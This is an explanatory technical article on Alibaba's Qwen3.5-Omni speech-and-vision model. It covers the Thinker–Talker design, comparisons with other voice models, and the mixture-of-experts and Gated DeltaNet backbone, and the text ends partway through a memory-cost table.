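# Qwen3.5-Omni: the Thinker–Talker architecture, its hybrid mixture-of-experts backbone and its training data

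## What Qwen3.5-Omni is and where it came from

Qwen3.5-Omni is a family of AI models from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The models take in text, images, sound and video, and answer in text or live speech. Alibaba announced the family on 30 March 2026, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) described its design in April. The two main neural networks are the Thinker, which processes all the inputs and writes the answer as text, and the Talker, which uses that text and its context to produce speech.

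A person can talk to the model as on a phone call, point a camera at something and ask about it, or upload a recording and get a summary. Users can ask for faster, quieter or more emotional speech during a conversation, and they can supply a voice sample for the model to imitate. The model can also run a web search or call other software when a question needs it. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, a news article on the launch, describes some of the team's demonstrations. In one, the model broke a three-minute documentary about lions into scenes and listed every speaker, cut and sound. In another, it built a working snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. According to the Qwen team, nobody trained the model specifically to write code this way. The training data is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many similar examples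 it contained.

### One model instead of a chain

The usual alternative is a chain of three programs. A speech recognizer transcribes the user's words, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. Only text passes from one program to the next, so much of the information in the audio is lost. The transcript of "Fine, do it your way" is the same whether the speaker is agreeing or starting a quarrel. Transcripts also leave out a smoke alarm in the background and the long pause before a reluctant "yes". The synthesizer receives only the text of the reply, so it has no information about whether the user was whispering. Engineers can add separate detectors for emotion or background noise, but each detector passes on only the kind of information its designers anticipated.

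The chain does keep its parts separable. A developer can replace the recognizer without touching the language model, measure the errors of each part, and read the transcript to find where a conversation went wrong. The language model also works from text, the medium it handles best. After a first round of fine-tuning Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team still saw a "substantial gap" between the model's answers to spoken questions and its answers to typed ones, and added a training stage to narrow it. A chain avoids that problem, but its language model has to work with the recognizer's mistakes.

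In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Thinker takes in sound directly, without a transcript. It still generates its answer as text before the Talker converts it to speech, but the Talker also receives the earlier conversation and the Thinker's internal representations of what the user said and showed. The Talker can therefore fit loudness and emotion to the situation, which a synthesizer that receives only a sentence cannot do.

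### The concepts the design relies on

A token, the unit such a model reads or writes, is a piece of text, a slice of sound or a patch of an image. Qwen3.5-Omni has a vocabulary of about 250,000 text pieces, and each of its sound tokens covers 160 milliseconds, so a second of sound takes 6.25 tokens. Its context length, the number of tokens it can handle at once, is 256,000 in round figures (262,144 exactly). Ten hours of sound come to 225,000 tokens, so a recording of that length fits, with some room left for the question and the answer.

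Both the Thinker and the Talker are variants of the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token up to and including that one, then turns the results into weights that are proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*) and add up to 1, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The output is the weighted average of the values, so a token contributes more when its key matches the query well.

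Earlier keys and values stay the same when a new token arrives, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. But the cache grows with the input, and the hardware has to read all of it for each new token. After ten hours of audio, it has to read 225,000 keys and as many values in every full-attention layer for each token of the answer. To limit this, Qwen3.5-Omni uses hybrid attention, in which some layers use full attention and others, called Gated DeltaNet layers, keep a memory of fixed size.

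The other main step in a transformer layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces that single network with many parallel sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) determines how much memory the model needs, while the number active for each token determines how much computation that token takes. Qwen puts both counts in its model names, so "30B-A3B" means 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active.

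To produce speech, the model also needs a speech codec, which compresses a sound wave into a short series of entries from fixed tables, or codebooks, and can turn the entries back into sound. This lets a network predict speech step by step, much as it predicts text. The Talker generates speech as codec frames. Each frame represents a short slice of speech with one entry from each of several codebooks.

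### Three generations in a year

Qwen3.5-Omni is the third model in its line.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights | Main changes in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | March 2025 | 3B and 7B versions | Open | Split into Thinker and Talker |
| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | 30B, 3B active | Open | Mixture of experts in both networks; AuT audio encoder; several codebooks for speech |
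| Qwen3.5-Omni | Announced 30 March 2026; report in April | "Hundreds of billions", no exact count | Unpublished | Hybrid attention in both networks; 256,000-token context; ARIA |

Qwen3-Omni was released in September 2025. The software developer Simon Willison wrote about the release on his weblog that day, so The Decoder's date of April 2025 is a mistake.

The Qwen Team lists five technical upgrades over Qwen3-Omni:

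1. Both the Thinker and the Talker now combine a mixture of experts with hybrid attention, which makes long inputs cheaper to process.
2. The context grows to 256,000 tokens, enough for more than ten hours of audio or over 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second.
3. The Talker represents speech with several codebooks, so the system can turn a single codec frame into sound immediately.
4. ARIA, a rule for mixing text and speech tokens in one stream, makes the speech more natural and more robust.
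5. Speech recognition now covers 113 languages and dialects, and speech synthesis covers 36.

The third item is hardly an upgrade. Elsewhere in the same document, the team credits this way of representing speech to Qwen3-Omni, and Qwen already advertises a multi-codebook design with minimal delay on its page for that older model. The context length did jump, from 32,000 tokens according to The Decoder.

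Language coverage also grew, although the team's figures for speech generation conflict. Qwen3-Omni recognized speech in 19 languages and spoke 10. The abstract of the Qwen3.5-Omni technical report also gives 10 for speech generation, but the body lists 36, made up of 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects. Alibaba Cloud's customer guide, *Omni-modal overview*, also gives 36 for speech output. The 10 in the abstract is probably left over from Qwen3-Omni.

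### Variants and access

Alibaba announced three variants, from largest to smallest: Plus, Flash and Light. The technical report has measurements only for Plus and Flash, and Alibaba Cloud offers those two and does not mention Light. All three are "instruct" models, which answer directly. Despite the Thinker's name, they have no "thinking mode", in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

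Customers use the models through an API, which lets their software send requests to Alibaba's servers. One version handles uploaded files and another handles live conversation. The file version accepts up to three hours of audio, less than the ten hours given in the technical report. But it accepts an hour of video, far more than the report's 400 seconds, presumably at a lower resolution or with fewer frames.

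Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, the learned parameter values that would let outsiders run the model on their own machines and inspect it. The Decoder noted at the launch that this was a break with Qwen3-Omni and with the Qwen3.5 text models. Nothing suggests that Alibaba has released the weights since. The release news on Qwen's GitHub page runs to August 2026 and lists no Omni model among its recent entries, but the page covers the company's language models, so an Omni release might well appear elsewhere. Size alone does not explain the decision, because the same page announces open weights for a text model with 2.4 trillion parameters. On 30 November 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Audio-Jev, which is easy to confuse with Qwen3.5-Omni because it also builds on Qwen3.5 and takes in sound. But as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev音频模型*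 (2026), that model outputs only judgments, such as the probability that two recordings come from the same speaker.

Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, so nobody outside the company can count its layers or check how many experts each token uses. The best available evidence comes from related open models. The Qwen Team took the architecture of both the Thinker and the Talker from Qwen3.5, whose text models anyone can download, and kept much of the streaming speech design of Qwen3-Omni. These models are good evidence for how a type of component works in Qwen3.5-Omni, but weaker evidence for any particular number, such as its layer count.

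### How large it is

The Qwen Team writes that the model "scales to hundreds of billions of parameters", but doesn't give an exact count or say which variant it means. A better estimate for Omni-Plus has to come from a comparison with other Qwen models. The team claims that Qwen3.5-Omni loses nothing on text and images against "same-size" Qwen models, and it compares Omni-Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus, which it describes as the text-only counterpart. Willison quotes Junyang Lin, then Qwen's lead developer, identifying the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus as the API version of "397B", which is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active.

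The Thinker in Omni-Plus probably has about 397 billion parameters, though this is an inference that Alibaba has not confirmed. The training supports the estimate, because the team started the language-model part of Qwen3.5-Omni from the parameters of Qwen3.5, which is simplest when the two networks have the same shape. The whole system would be somewhat larger, since the estimate leaves out the Talker and the encoders for sound and images.

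Omni-Flash's size can only be inferred from the text model Qwen 3.5 Flash. The research group Epoch AI, in *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, lists that model at 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. If the Omni models follow the same naming, Omni-Flash is less than a tenth the size of Omni-Plus, and "hundreds of billions" applies only to Plus. The Qwen team confirms only a "substantial scale difference" between the two.

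### The successor

Qwen3.5-Omni was Alibaba's newest Omni model for less than six months. On 18 September 2026 the company released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, with a context of 1 million tokens. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) reports Alibaba's result that the new model's average score across 30 evaluations was more than 26% above that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The launch article by 凤凰网, *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), gives some of the gains behind that average: 36.5 points on WildClawBench-MM and 22.3 on AgenticVBench, in work that involves coding, tools and long tasks. Because the average includes these large gains, it is a poor guide to how much better the model understands sound or video. In one experiment Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash spent 12 hours improving the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, and cut that model's character error rate on Sichuanese speech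 from 25.79% to 15.30%.

凤凰网 reports that the price fell by over 98% for an hour of audio input and by over 93% for an hour of audio and video together. Input now costs as little as 0.8 yuan per million tokens, according to TechNode.

It is unclear whether Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash keeps the Thinker–Talker design, because Alibaba's customer guide and the launch coverage describe the model's abilities but not its internal structure. The standard version produces only text, so it may not need a Talker, but a separate Realtime version also speaks. A day later, Alibaba released a related model, the simultaneous interpreter Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate. 杨 (2026), in *阿里千问发布同声传译大模型 Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate，支持原文译文同帧同出*, describes it as a Thinker and a Talker on a hybrid mixture of experts. Alibaba was evidently still building on the design in September, and the Realtime version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash quite possibly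 uses it too.

Alibaba has since tried a different design for live voice calls. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, released on 30 November, places the user's speech and the model's own speaking state on one timeline, so that it can listen while it talks. *千问Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live发布* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that it can also hand slow reasoning to a second model in the background. This brings back some of the separation of the old chain. Qwen3.5-Omni remains on sale alongside these newer models, and Alibaba Cloud still recommends it to customers who want to upload a recording and get a spoken answer.

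## How the Thinker and the Talker divide the work

The Thinker works out the words of a reply and the Talker works out how to say them, with smaller networks before and after. Suppose someone holding a sleeping baby points a phone at the oven and whispers, "Is the oven still on?" A red light glows on the front panel, so the Thinker should answer "Yes, it's still on", and the Talker should say it quietly.

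### One question from start to finish

1. The encoders turn sound and pictures into vectors. AuT (Audio Transformer), the audio encoder, takes in the sound wave and puts out one vector for every 160 milliseconds, so a question of 2.4 seconds becomes 15 vectors. The vision encoder takes in the video frames and puts out vectors for the patches of each frame.
2. The Thinker takes in these vectors in a single sequence, together with its instructions, the earlier conversation and timestamps written as text. It puts out the answer one text token at a time. Along the way, its layers compute a representation, or hidden state, for every token in the sequence. This is a vector that combines the token with information from the tokens before it.
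3. The Talker takes in the answer as the Thinker writes it, the earlier text, and representations of the sound and images. It puts out speech as a series of codec frames, but fills in only the first entry of each frame.
4. The MTP (multi-token prediction) module takes in the Talker's result for a frame and puts out the remaining entries.
5. Code2Wav, a convolutional network, takes in the finished frames and puts out the sound wave that the user hears.

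These steps overlap. The Thinker processes the start of the question while the user is still whispering the end, and the Talker can start speaking the word "Yes" while the Thinker is still generating the rest of the answer. ARIA keeps the text and speech aligned.

The Thinker has most of the model's parameters. Alibaba has not published component sizes for Qwen3.5-Omni, but the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives them for the previous model. Its Thinker had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and its Talker had 3 billion, with 300 million active. The sound encoder had 650 million parameters, the image encoder 540 million, Code2Wav 200 million, and the MTP module 80 million.

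If the user wants a written answer, the process stops after the second step. In open software that runs Qwen3-Omni, a text-only reply uses only the Thinker stage (Red Hat, 2026). The separation also helps engineers who run the model for many users. The open-source project vLLM (2026) tunes the Thinker, the Talker and Code2Wav separately because each slows down for a different reason.

### The same words, spoken differently

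The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists three inputs to the Talker: the text of earlier turns, "multimodal representations" (vectors for what the user said and showed), and the text of the Thinker's current answer as it streams in.

If the same kitchen were full of smoke and the user shouted the same question over an alarm, the Thinker would write the same answer, "Yes, it's still on." The Talker should murmur it to the user who whispered but say it loudly and urgently to the one who shouted. It can't tell which delivery is right from the text alone, but it can from the representations of the whisper or the alarm.

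The Qwen Team's speech generation tests do not measure how well the Talker adapts to such situations. In most of them, the model reads a supplied text in the voice of a sample recording, and the team counts wrong words and compares the model's voice with the recording.

### How the connection changed

The Thinker–Talker design began with Qwen2.5-Omni. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares the Thinker to a brain and the Talker to a mouth. The team separated them to keep text and speech from disrupting each other during training. For each text token in the answer, that first Talker received both the token and the Thinker's representation of it.

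The team thought the Talker needed both the Thinker's representations and its text tokens. A system that speaks while it is still writing has to choose a tone for its first words before it has written the rest. An answer that begins "You passed" might continue with "the exam" or with "out". The Thinker uses its representation of "passed" to predict the next word, so that vector already contains clues about what is coming, which the Talker could use to choose a tone. But the representations mostly reflect meaning, not sound. "Sofa" and "couch" may have very similar vectors though they sound nothing alike, so the Talker also needed the exact tokens.

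In Qwen3-Omni, the team stopped giving the Talker the Thinker's representations of text. It kept the representations of sound and images, and gave two reasons for the new arrangement:

- For text, the tokens and their embeddings contain effectively the same information. (An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token.)
- Speech that has to fit the audio and video needs the other representations. In speech translation, for example, the Talker needs them to preserve the original speaker's prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and timbre (the character of the voice).

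Only the first reason supports the removal, because the second explains what the team kept. The first reason is true of embeddings, but the Thinker's deeper representations also depend on everything earlier in the sequence. In principle the Talker could infer the same information from the tokens and its other inputs, but it is a tenth of the Thinker's size and has to repeat work the Thinker has already done. The change therefore probably reduces the Talker's ability to predict how a sentence will continue.

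The team does not report a controlled comparison of the two versions. From one generation to the next, the word error rate on the SEED test of reading aloud fell from 1.42% to 1.07% in Chinese and from 2.33% to 1.39% in English. But the team also changed the speech codec and the networks, and a reading test does not measure whether the Talker got worse at anticipating tone.

Other software can now change the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. Suppose a hotel uses the model to answer its phone, and the Thinker writes "Checkout is at eleven." A lookup in the hotel's records changes "eleven" to "noon". Under the old design, the Talker would have received the word "noon" with a representation of "eleven". Now it receives only the corrected text. A safety filter can remove a sentence in the same way. Neither can change words the user has already heard, so the software has to hold the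 text briefly, which adds delay.

What the Talker receives is less clear for Qwen3.5-Omni. The body of the report gives the three inputs listed above. According to the caption of its architecture figure, the Talker receives "high-level representations directly from Thinker", and The Decoder describes the figure as showing "hidden states from the thinker". Neither specifies whether these representations cover the answer's text, as in Qwen2.5-Omni, or only sound and images.

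The second reading is more likely. The caption repeats the one in the Qwen3-Omni report word for word, and that model had already dropped the text representations. The team lists two architectural differences from Qwen3-Omni in the section on speech generation, a dedicated system prompt for the Talker and ARIA, and neither restores the text representations. vLLM's description of the older Talker's input as "hidden states and embeddings" also fits, if the hidden states stand for sound and images and the embeddings for text. The Qwen3.5-Omni report does not specify which of the Thinker's layers supplies the representations.

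### Separate instructions for the answer and the voice

Once the team had removed the text representations, it could give the Thinker and the Talker different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The Thinker's prompt controls the style of the answer, and the Talker's controls the style of the speech. For example, a museum could tell the Thinker to answer in two sentences that a ten-year-old would understand, and give the Talker a description of a slow, warm voice. The museum could later try another voice without rewriting the instructions for the answers.

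The Qwen Team presents the Talker's dedicated prompt as a change from Qwen3-Omni, although the report on that model already mentions distinct prompts. The change seems to be that the prompt can now combine a written description of a voice with codec frames from a recording, which is also how the model clones voices. The team writes that the prompt gives finer control than the conventional speaker embedding, which describes a voice with a vector.

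The two prompts can also conflict. If the Talker's prompt specifies a cheerful voice and the Thinker writes a message of condolence, the Talker has to reconcile them. The team describes no other component that would do this.

### Long conversations

The Thinker accepts 262,144 tokens of context, while the team extended the Talker's context only to "64k" during training. If "64k" means 65,536 tokens, that is enough for about 2.9 hours of sound at 6.25 tokens a second. The real limit is lower because the context must also hold text and the speech the Talker generates.

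Video would fill the Talker's context much sooner. The Thinker's full context holds only a little over 400 seconds of 720p video, so each second takes roughly 650 tokens. If the Talker receives a representation for each of these tokens, its context is full after about 100 seconds.

The report does not explain how longer conversations reach the Talker. The system might drop the oldest material, keep the old text but discard the sound and images, or run the Talker beyond the length used in training, at some risk to quality. In ordinary conversation this probably matters little, because the right tone depends mostly on the last few exchanges. It could matter more if a user uploads a three-hour meeting, the longest recording that Alibaba Cloud accepts, and asks the model to repeat the first speaker's opening remark in the same tone. The recording comes to 67,500 sound tokens, slightly more than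 the Talker's context can hold. The Thinker can find the words, but the Talker may no longer have any representation of how they sounded.

### One network instead of two

Other developers have used one large network for both text and speech. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the research lab Kyutai that can listen and speak at the same time, which engineers call full duplex. Every 80 milliseconds, its main network takes in a slice of the user's sound. The system then produces one text token and eight sound tokens for its own side of the conversation, even when it is silent. The researchers call the text an "inner monologue". The system also has a smaller network that fills in the sound tokens, much as the MTP module does in Qwen's design.

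*GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler arrangement. Its network alternates between writing 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, which last about two seconds. The researchers chose this ratio so that the text would always stay ahead of the speech.

| | Qwen3.5-Omni | Moshi | GLM-4-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large networks | Two | One, built on a 7B text model | One, built on a 9B text model |
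| Delay before speech | 235 ms (Flash) or 435 ms (Plus), theoretical | 160 ms theoretical, 200 ms in practice | Time to generate 23 tokens, plus processing |
| Overlapping speech | Takes turns, but users can interrupt | Yes | Takes turns |

All three systems write text as well as speech, and experiments show that writing an answer as text first helps, whether one or two networks then produce the speech. When Défossez and colleagues added the inner monologue to Moshi, its accuracy on a set of spoken questions called Llama Questions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. (Zeng and colleagues reprint these two numbers as Moshi's scores for spoken and written answers, but the lower one belongs to a version without the inner monologue.) GLM-4-Voice's base model scored 64.7% on the same questions when it answered in text and 50.7% when it answered directly in speech.

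#### Reasoning

Teaching a text model to speak can make it worse at other tasks. Moshi scored 49.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the text model it was built on had scored 54.3%, even though Kyutai used pure text for half of the training batches in Moshi's main pretraining stage. The drop was much larger on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Kyutai's researchers attribute part of that drop to their conversational training data, which contained few questions with complicated sentences.

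Qwen's Thinker also trains on sound, but it never generates speech tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 94.2% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, against 94.3% for its text-only counterpart. This fits the team's view that text and speech interfere with each other when one network produces both. The evidence is weak, because Omni-Plus is much larger and newer than Moshi and its training differs in many other ways.

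GLM-4-Voice provides more direct evidence of the problem. During fine-tuning, the network learned to write answers faster than to speak them. Zeng and colleagues therefore split each training example into a text task and a speech task, and went through the text tasks 4 times and the speech tasks 20 times. Qwen's Thinker and Talker are separate networks, so each can have its own training schedule.

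Still, two networks do not guarantee better answers. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade transcripts of spoken answers to general questions on a scale from 1 to 10. LLaMA-Omni, which adds a separate speech module to a text model, scored 3.50, while the single-network models GLM-4-Voice and Moshi scored 5.40 and 2.42. The quality of the underlying text model and the training data probably matters more than the number of networks.

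#### Delay and overlapping speech

The delays in the table come from different hardware, so they are not directly comparable. Qwen's delay is also counted from the end of the user's input, which leaves out the step in a live call where the system has to determine that the user has finished. A pause for thought can look much like the end of a question. Moshi has no fixed turns, so it does not need to decide separately when one has ended.

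Moshi's main strength is handling overlapping speech, such as when people say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking or start to answer before a question is over. Défossez and colleagues cite research that found overlap makes up 10 to 20% of the speaking time in human conversation. When Moshi generated both sides of a phone call, its speakers overlapped for up to 4.1 seconds a minute, compared with 3.3 seconds in real calls. Qwen3.5-Omni can detect that a user wants to interrupt, but the Qwen Team does not describe a continuous stream of the user's audio running alongside the Talker's speech.

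To learn this ability, Moshi needed conversations with each speaker on a separate channel. Kyutai had only 2,000 hours of real phone calls in that form for this stage, compared with 7 million hours of ordinary audio. Moshi's context is also short, at about five minutes, far less than Qwen's Talker can use.

#### Control

Splitting the work between the Thinker and the Talker makes it easier to check and change an answer before the user hears it. Moshi leaves a filter almost no time to act because it produces each word of text at about the same moment as its sound. GLM-4-Voice gives a filter more time because its text stays ahead of the speech.

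Even then, the text does not perfectly match what the user hears. Zeng and colleagues transcribed each model's speech and compared it with the model's written text. The two differed by 5.74% of words for GLM-4-Voice, 7.95% for Moshi and 9.18% for LLaMA-Omni, though some of these differences may be the speech recognizer's mistakes. A filter that checks only the text would miss any error a model makes when turning that text into speech, including in Qwen's design.

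The single-network design of GLM-4-Voice has an advantage in expression, because the same network generates both the words and the speech. Zeng and colleagues argue that in systems such as LLaMA-Omni, the language model controls the speech module's words but not its delivery. The criticism applies less to Qwen, because the Talker receives the conversation and representations of the user's voice as well as the answer. But the Thinker still outputs only text, so if that text includes a joking "Wonderful", the Talker has to infer the tone from the words and the context.

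Researchers have since tried to make full-duplex models more knowledgeable and easier to control. Moshi-RAG retrieves information while the conversation continues, and PersonaPlex lets developers set the voice and role. *Context Spanning* (2026) links full-duplex speech models to external language models, so it also divides the work between two networks, but its speech model can listen while it talks.

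## The hybrid mixture-of-experts backbone

Both the Thinker and the Talker use what the Qwen Team calls a "Hybrid MoE" design. "Hybrid" refers to the two kinds of attention layer, full attention and the fixed-memory Gated DeltaNet. "Mixture of experts" refers to the feed-forward layers between them. Alibaba also used "hybrid" more loosely in the Qwen3.5 release text, which Willison quotes, to describe that model's combination of Gated DeltaNet with a mixture of experts.

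The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no layer or expert counts for either network, but both build on the design of the open Qwen3.5 models, whose configurations are public. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a convenient example because the Thinker in Omni-Flash may well be about the same size.

### Four layers, repeated ten times

Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has an attention part followed by an expert part. On the model card, Qwen lists 40 layers in ten groups of four. Each group has three layers with Gated DeltaNet, then one with full attention.

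Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is more than eleven times as large and follows the same pattern, with 60 layers in fifteen groups, according to Qwen. Since the three-to-one ratio holds at both sizes, Qwen3.5-Omni very probably uses it too, whatever its layer count.

Each part of a layer adds its result to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so every token keeps its own vector (2,048 numbers long in the smaller model) from the first layer to the last. Gated DeltaNet therefore compresses only the information that passes between tokens, and the full-attention layers can still compute a separate key and value from each token's vector.

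### Routing tokens to experts

The expert part of each layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B contains 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token goes through the shared expert and eight of the others. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, give the formula for Qwen3-Next, an earlier Qwen model that also mixes Gated DeltaNet with full attention. In slightly simplified notation, the output for a token with vector *x* is:

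MoE(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ · Expertₑ(*x*) + *g* · Shared(*x*)

The router multiplies *x* by a learned matrix to get a score *s*ₑ for each expert, and keeps the experts with the highest scores. The sum includes only those experts. Their weights *w*ₑ are proportional to exp(*s*ₑ) and add up to 1. If the router kept two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The shared expert has a separate gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from *x*.

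*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, an unofficial diagram of a later model with the same layout, shows the steps in a different order. In the diagram, the router turns all 256 scores into weights, keeps the top eight and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is the same because the rescaling cancels the contribution of the other 248 scores.

Each expert is a small network with three weight matrices. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each matrix has 2,048 × 512 entries, so an expert has about 3.1 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 40 layers, the experts have about 32 billion parameters in total, nearly the whole model. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 1.1 billion parameters across all layers, less than 4% of the experts' total.

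The router and the experts learn together, without anyone assigning the experts subjects such as chemistry or French, and the resulting division of labor is often hard to describe. It also seems to be flexible. Tang and colleagues shrank Qwen3-Next by removing or merging experts, and tried several ways of ranking their importance. After they trained the smaller models on another 400 billion tokens, the choice of ranking made little difference, so the remaining experts had apparently taken over much of the work of those removed or merged.

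Qwen3.5-Omni sends text, sound tokens and image patches through its expert layers. Some experts may handle mostly sound, but outsiders would need the weights to find out.

### How Gated DeltaNet updates its memory

A Gated DeltaNet layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for each token, as full attention does. It uses the key and value to update a table of numbers *S*, called the state, and then discards them, whereas full attention stores them. The state has one row for each entry of a key and one column for each entry of a value. Each layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of this mechanism with their own states. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 32 heads per layer, and each state is 128 by 128.

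For each token, the layer also computes two gates between 0 and 1. The decay gate *α* controls how much of the old state survives, and the write gate *β* controls how strongly the new token changes it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the update as a series of short equations:

1. Fade the old state: *S*′ = *αS*.
2. Look up the value that the state now holds under the current key: *p* = *S*′ᵀ*k*.
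3. Compute the error, the difference between the new value and that prediction: *e* = *v* − *p*.
4. Write the correction under the same key: *S*ₙₑw = *S*′ + *β* *k* *e*ᵀ. (The entry of *k* *e*ᵀ in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th entry of *k* times the *j*th entry of *e*.)
5. Read the new state with the query: *y* = *S*ₙₑwᵀ*q*.

Substituting the first three equations into the fourth gives the whole update in one line, where *I* is the identity matrix:

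*S*ₙₑw = *α*(*I* − *β* *k* *k*ᵀ)*S* + *β* *k* *v*ᵀ

The first term erases part of what the state held under *k*, and the second writes the new value there. Plain linear attention, the simplest method of this kind, adds *k* *v*ᵀ to the state for every token without erasing anything.

Steps 2 to 4 are the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960. They amount to one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on the squared error ½‖*S*′ᵀ*k* − *v*‖², with *β* as the learning rate. In effect, the layer's memory is a tiny network that is trained on each key and value as the layer processes them.

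The layer scales every key to length 1. With *β* = 1, a key of this length erases the old value exactly, whereas a key of length 2 would multiply it by −3, and the numbers would grow rapidly as this repeated. Before compressing anything, the layer also mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens just before it, which helps it pick up local patterns.

The decay gate sets how long a memory lasts. If *α* stays at 0.999, old content loses half its strength after about 693 tokens, or 111 seconds of audio at Qwen3.5-Omni's rate of 6.25 tokens a second. At 0.99, this takes about 69 tokens, or 11 seconds. But the layer computes *α* for each token, so it can keep its memory through a long explanation and drop most of it when the subject changes.

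### A worked example

Suppose a head's keys and values have only two entries each. The key for "mug" is (1, 0) and the key for "phone" is (0, 1). The value for "on the table" is (1, 0) and the value for "on the shelf" is (0, 1). The state starts at zero, and both gates are 1, a value that real gates approach but never reach.

The model first reads that the mug is on the table. The state holds nothing under "mug", so the prediction is (0, 0), the error is (1, 0), and the layer writes (1, 0) into the first row. Next it reads that the phone is on the table and writes (1, 0) into the second row in the same way.

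Then someone moves the mug to the shelf. The key is (1, 0) again, and the state now predicts (1, 0), the table. The new value is (0, 1), the shelf, so the error is (−1, 1). Adding the error to the first row gives (0, 1). The layer has replaced "table" with "shelf" for the mug and left the phone's value unchanged.

The table compares what different rules return after these three tokens. The correct answers are (0, 1) for the mug and (1, 0) for the phone.

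| Update rule | Mug | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Decay without correction, *α* = 0.5 at the third token | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Gated DeltaNet, both gates at 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Gated DeltaNet, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.8 at the third token | (0.18, 0.8) | (0.9, 0) |

After the mug moves, plain linear attention keeps both the table and the shelf as its location. Decay without correction weakens the mug's old location, but it weakens the phone's location just as much, even though the phone never moved. Gated DeltaNet mainly changes the mug's entry.

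*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced the method by combining two earlier ones, taking the decay gate from Mamba2 and the correction from DeltaNet. Without the correction, Mamba2 can erase one association only by fading all of them. DeltaNet cannot quickly clear its memory when the context changes because it has no decay gate.

Each state depends on the one before it, so processing tokens one at a time would make training slow. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by splitting the text into chunks. Within a chunk, a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, handle all the tokens together, and only the final state passes to the next chunk. The Qwen Team has since written its own software for this step, FlashQLA. It measured FlashQLA at two to three times the speed of an existing open implementation in the forward pass and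 about twice the speed in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors.

### The gate on full attention

The full-attention layers in Qwen3.5 also have a gate, but it serves a different purpose. In ordinary attention, the weights on the earlier tokens always add up to 1. A head that detects the current speaker's name, for example, must therefore return an average of values even when no earlier token contains a name. The layer then adds that average, which is noise, to the token's vector.

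Gated attention lets the head return almost nothing. If *a* is the weighted average of the values, the layer computes

output = *W*ₒ[σ(*W*_g *x*) ⊙ *a*]

where *W*ₒ and *W*_g are learned matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a gate entry is 0.02, only 2% of that entry of the average gets through. The gate depends on the current token's vector *x*, so the same head can be almost silent for one token and fully active for the next.

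Gated DeltaNet has a similar gate on its output. Yang and colleagues used SiLU for this gate, a function whose output has no upper limit. The Qwen Team replaced SiLU with σ and saw consistent improvements.

The full-attention layers also have a position encoding, which indicates how far apart two tokens are. Gated DeltaNet processes tokens in order, so it already has some information about their order. The Qwen Team tried removing the position encoding and saw little difference during pretraining. But after later training, the model without it was much more likely to generate text without stopping, so the team kept the encoding.

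Qwen3.5-Omni's position encoding, TM-RoPE, gives each token coordinates in time, height and width. If the model follows Qwen3.5's design, only its full-attention layers, a quarter of the total, would use those coordinates directly. The Gated DeltaNet layers would get them indirectly, through what the full-attention layers have added to each token's vector.

### How much memory the design saves

The published configuration of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is enough to estimate roughly how large the KV cache is. Each full-attention layer has 16 query heads but only 2 key-value heads. For every token, the layer stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each for both key-value heads, or 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, a full context of 262,144 tokens takes 537 megabytes per layer.

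| At 262,144 tokens | 10 full-attention layers, as in the real model | 40 full-attention layers, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
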